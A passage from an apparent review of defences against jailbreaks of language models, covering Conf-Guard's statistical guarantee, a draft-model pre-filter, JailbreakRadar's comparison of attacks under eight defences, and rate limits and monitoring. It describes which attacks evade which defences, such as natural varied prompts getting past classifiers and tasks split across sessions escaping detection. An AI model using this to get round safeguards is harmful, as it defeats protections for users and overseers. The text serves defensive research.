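The defence cut the average success rate of the seven attacks from 74.9% to 14.5%. The average fell from 79.0% to 12.5% for the five attacks used in training and from 64.6% to 19.6% for the other two, so the defence was somewhat weaker against unfamiliar attacks but still useful. The defended model answered innocent single prompts about as often as the original. The tests don't measure how often it would wrongly refuse a nurse or a novelist whose legitimate questions become more specific over several turns,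 where a conversation-level defence seems most likely to make mistakes. The attackers also hadn't been trained against this defence, and such training greatly improved SEMA-Auto's results on other models.

### Conf-Guard and its guarantee

Most defences come with a measured success rate and no promise about the next attack. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, offer a statistical guarantee. Their method works as follows:

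1. After each turn, the guard gives the conversation a score $s$. A low score means that a jailbreak looks likely.
2. If the score is at or below a threshold $\lambda$, the guard ends the conversation before the user sees the latest reply.
3. To set the threshold, the developer collects $n$ attack conversations and marks the first harmful reply in each.
4. The developer chooses the share of attacks to stop, $\gamma$, and uses the lowest threshold that would have stopped enough of the collected attacks in time.

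Let $\tau_i(\lambda)$ be the last turn that the user sees in conversation $i$, and $\tau_i^*$ the last turn before the first harmful reply. "Enough" then means

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\tau_i(\lambda) \le \tau_i^*\right] \ge \frac{n+1}{n}\,\gamma,$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the guard stopped the conversation in time and 0 if it didn't. For the next attack, the guarantee is

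$$P\left(\tau_{n+1}(\lambda) \le \tau_{n+1}^*\right) \ge \gamma.$$

Suppose a developer has 99 attacks and wants to stop 90%. The formula requires a threshold that stops 90 of the 99. To find it, the developer can sort the attacks by the lowest threshold that would have stopped each one in time, from lowest to highest, and use the 90th threshold. If the next attack comes from the same source, adding it to the list makes 100 places, and it is equally likely to belong in any of them. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90, where the guard would stop it.

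The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so a guard that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it. A very small collection of attacks forces the guard to do this. With 15 attacks and a target of 95%, the formula requires the guard to stop 15.2 attacks, more than the collection contains. Whether Conf-Guard is useful depends on how well its score separates attacks from ordinary conversations. For this score, the researchers combined existing jailbreak classifiers with a measure of how far a turn's meaning lies from a collection of innocent turns.

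With the threshold set to block 5% of harmless conversations, between 3.4% and 12.5% of attacks by AI systems got through. Attacks by people were harder to stop. When the researchers replayed human messages from Li and colleagues' 2024 study to a target they had instructed to be unusually compliant, 47.2% of the attacks got through, compared with 56.2% for the best existing classifier.

Most of the classifiers scored here read only the latest turn, and adding the earlier turns didn't always help. On all four sets of AI-generated attacks, Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, missed more attacks when it also read the earlier turns. On one set, it missed 73.1% instead of 47.6%. A classifier may need training on how attacks develop before it can make good use of a long conversation.

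The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the new attack could have been any member of the developer's collection. Turns within a conversation may depend on each other in any way, so the assumption can still hold when an attacker adapts during a conversation, but it breaks when an attacker uses a new method. When the researchers set the threshold using ten attack strategies and tested it on three others (ActorAttack, Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door), the guarantee held with most of the classifiers but failed with some. Exchangeability is least plausible for an attacker who has trained against the guard, because their conversations come from a source that didn't exist when the developer set the threshold.

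The guarantee also covers only one conversation, so an attacker who keeps starting new ones can have a much higher chance of succeeding at least once.

### Testing a message on a small model first

Transfer between models can help the defender too. The safeguard in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* sends each message to a tiny "draft" model before the real target sees it. The draft model, which has about 125 million parameters, writes 20 quick replies. Llama Guard 2 then labels each reply $\ell_i = 1$ if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The safeguard blocks the message if

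$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \ell_i > 0.15,$$

which means at least four unsafe replies. The jailbreak doesn't have to work reliably on the draft model. Ordinary messages almost never produce an unsafe draft, so even a few are suspicious.

The safeguard reduced the share of missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with running Llama Guard 2 on the message alone. The reduction was 57% for GCG, which adds odd-looking strings to a request, but only 7.7% for AutoDAN, an older attack that evolves readable prompts from handwritten ones. The safeguard accepted 98% of innocent prompts, the same share as Llama Guard 2, although these were general writing and reasoning tasks that a filter has little reason to block. It took between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds to catch an attack, whereas waiting for the large model's full reply and checking it could take minutes.

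The defense depends on jailbreaks transferring to the draft model. If a jailbreak works on the target but not on the draft model, the drafts look harmless and the message goes through. Transfer rates varied considerably across draft models and attacks, and generating more drafts hardly raised them. The experiments also used only single messages, so they don't show whether such a small model could respond sensibly to the fifth turn of a conversation.

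### Fixed patterns and varied language under eight defences

The difference between GCG and AutoDAN suggests that a defence's success depends heavily on the kind of attack. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, the published version of their 2024 comparison, tested this more broadly. They ran 16 single-message attacks under eight defences, first separately and then all together. The defences included a reminder to the model to behave responsibly, a check for unnatural text and several safety classifiers. These are some of the success rates in percent, averaged over the target models:

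| Attack | How it gets its messages | No added defence | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Handwritten template | 62 | 0 |
| GPTFuzzer | Altered templates | 58 | 0 |
| LAA | Automatic search from a template | 87 | 0 |
| PAIR | A model writes and revises them | 64 | 16 |
| TAP | A model writes, revises and filters them | 65 | 19 |
| DrAttack | Substitutes harmless-looking synonyms | 63 | 36 |

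LAA was the strongest attack when no defences were added, but it failed once they were. Meta's Prompt Guard, a small classifier, was enough to reduce LAA's success rate to zero, but it lowered PAIR's only from 64% to 56%. Chu and colleagues point out that varied, natural messages are harder to tell from ordinary ones. Developers therefore have good reason to test against attacker models, since a defence that stops every known template may recognise only templates.

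The surviving 16% and 19% may partly reflect the choice of requests, since the targets answered 42% of the same requests with no jailbreak and no added defence. Combining defences also blocks more innocent messages. If eight filters each independently blocked 2% of them, together they would block about 15%.

### Limits and monitoring outside the model

A company can also limit how often someone may try. Miah and colleagues' results with AutoDAN-Turbo, which they used as a single-message test, show how such a limit interacts with the model's own resistance:

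| Target model | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 81.7% | 90.8% |
| The same model with their defence | 11.7% | 21.7% | 38.3% |

Cutting the attacker from ten attempts to three lowers success by about a quarter on the original model and by more than two thirds on the defended one. Limiting attempts therefore works better alongside a resistant model than in place of one. The company also has to decide what counts as an attempt. Honest users will probably rephrase questions that the model wrongly refuses, so a limit on refused requests would hurt these users most.

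Conversation-level detection can similarly miss an attacker who divides a task between sessions, as some of the criminals in the Talos logs did. To see the connection, a company has to link conversations by account and keep them long enough to compare. Some of those records will concern people's health, legal troubles or private lives. Others could steal the stored records or demand access to them, and an employee may read them when investigating an alert. A company could reduce the intrusion by keeping only risk scores and deleting the text sooner, but a reviewer would then have less evidence for deciding whether an alert was a mistake.

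False alarms are a serious problem because attacks are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and a monitor catches 90% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of innocent conversations. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 attacks and about 10,000 innocent conversations, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. Linking a user's sessions makes this worse if a single alert is enough to flag an account. At the same error rate, someone who has 100 innocent conversations has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Such alerts can justify a closer automated check but are poor grounds for closing an account.

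### Whether to publish attack methods

Several of these defences depend on published attacks. Miah and colleagues ran five to get training data, and Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem gave their attacker 13 strategies from earlier research. If companies kept such methods secret, outsiders would struggle to build defences or check a company's claims about its own model. Rahman and colleagues use a similar argument to defend releasing X-Teaming's code and data. They add that motivated attackers would probably find the same weaknesses on their own.

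That last point is weaker than it sounds, because publication affects how soon attackers find a weakness and how many of them can use it. A published attack works immediately, while a developer needs time to retrain a model, and nobody can recall downloaded copies of a model's weights. Publication can also spare attackers the work that takes the most skill. But the criminals in the Talos logs relied mostly on simple lies, so there is little sign that sophisticated published methods have contributed much to misuse so far.

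Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on what researchers publish. A template helps defenders more than a program that writes new messages does, and a trained attack model also saves its user the cost of training. XGuard-Train falls in between. It leaves out the harmful answers but has to include the attacker's messages, because a model can't learn to refuse messages it never sees.

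It is probably best to publish descriptions, measurements and safety data, but to restrict access to trained attacker models and to messages that still work on current models, at least until developers have had time to respond. Some researchers already do part of this. Rahman and colleagues require users to agree to research and defensive use, Miah and colleagues plan to release their conversations under a research-only licence, and Chu and colleagues promised to report their findings to the developers of the affected models. But restricting access makes results harder to check. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their attackers with SEMA using trained models that SEMA's developers provided, and a researcher without those models could not repeat the comparison directly.
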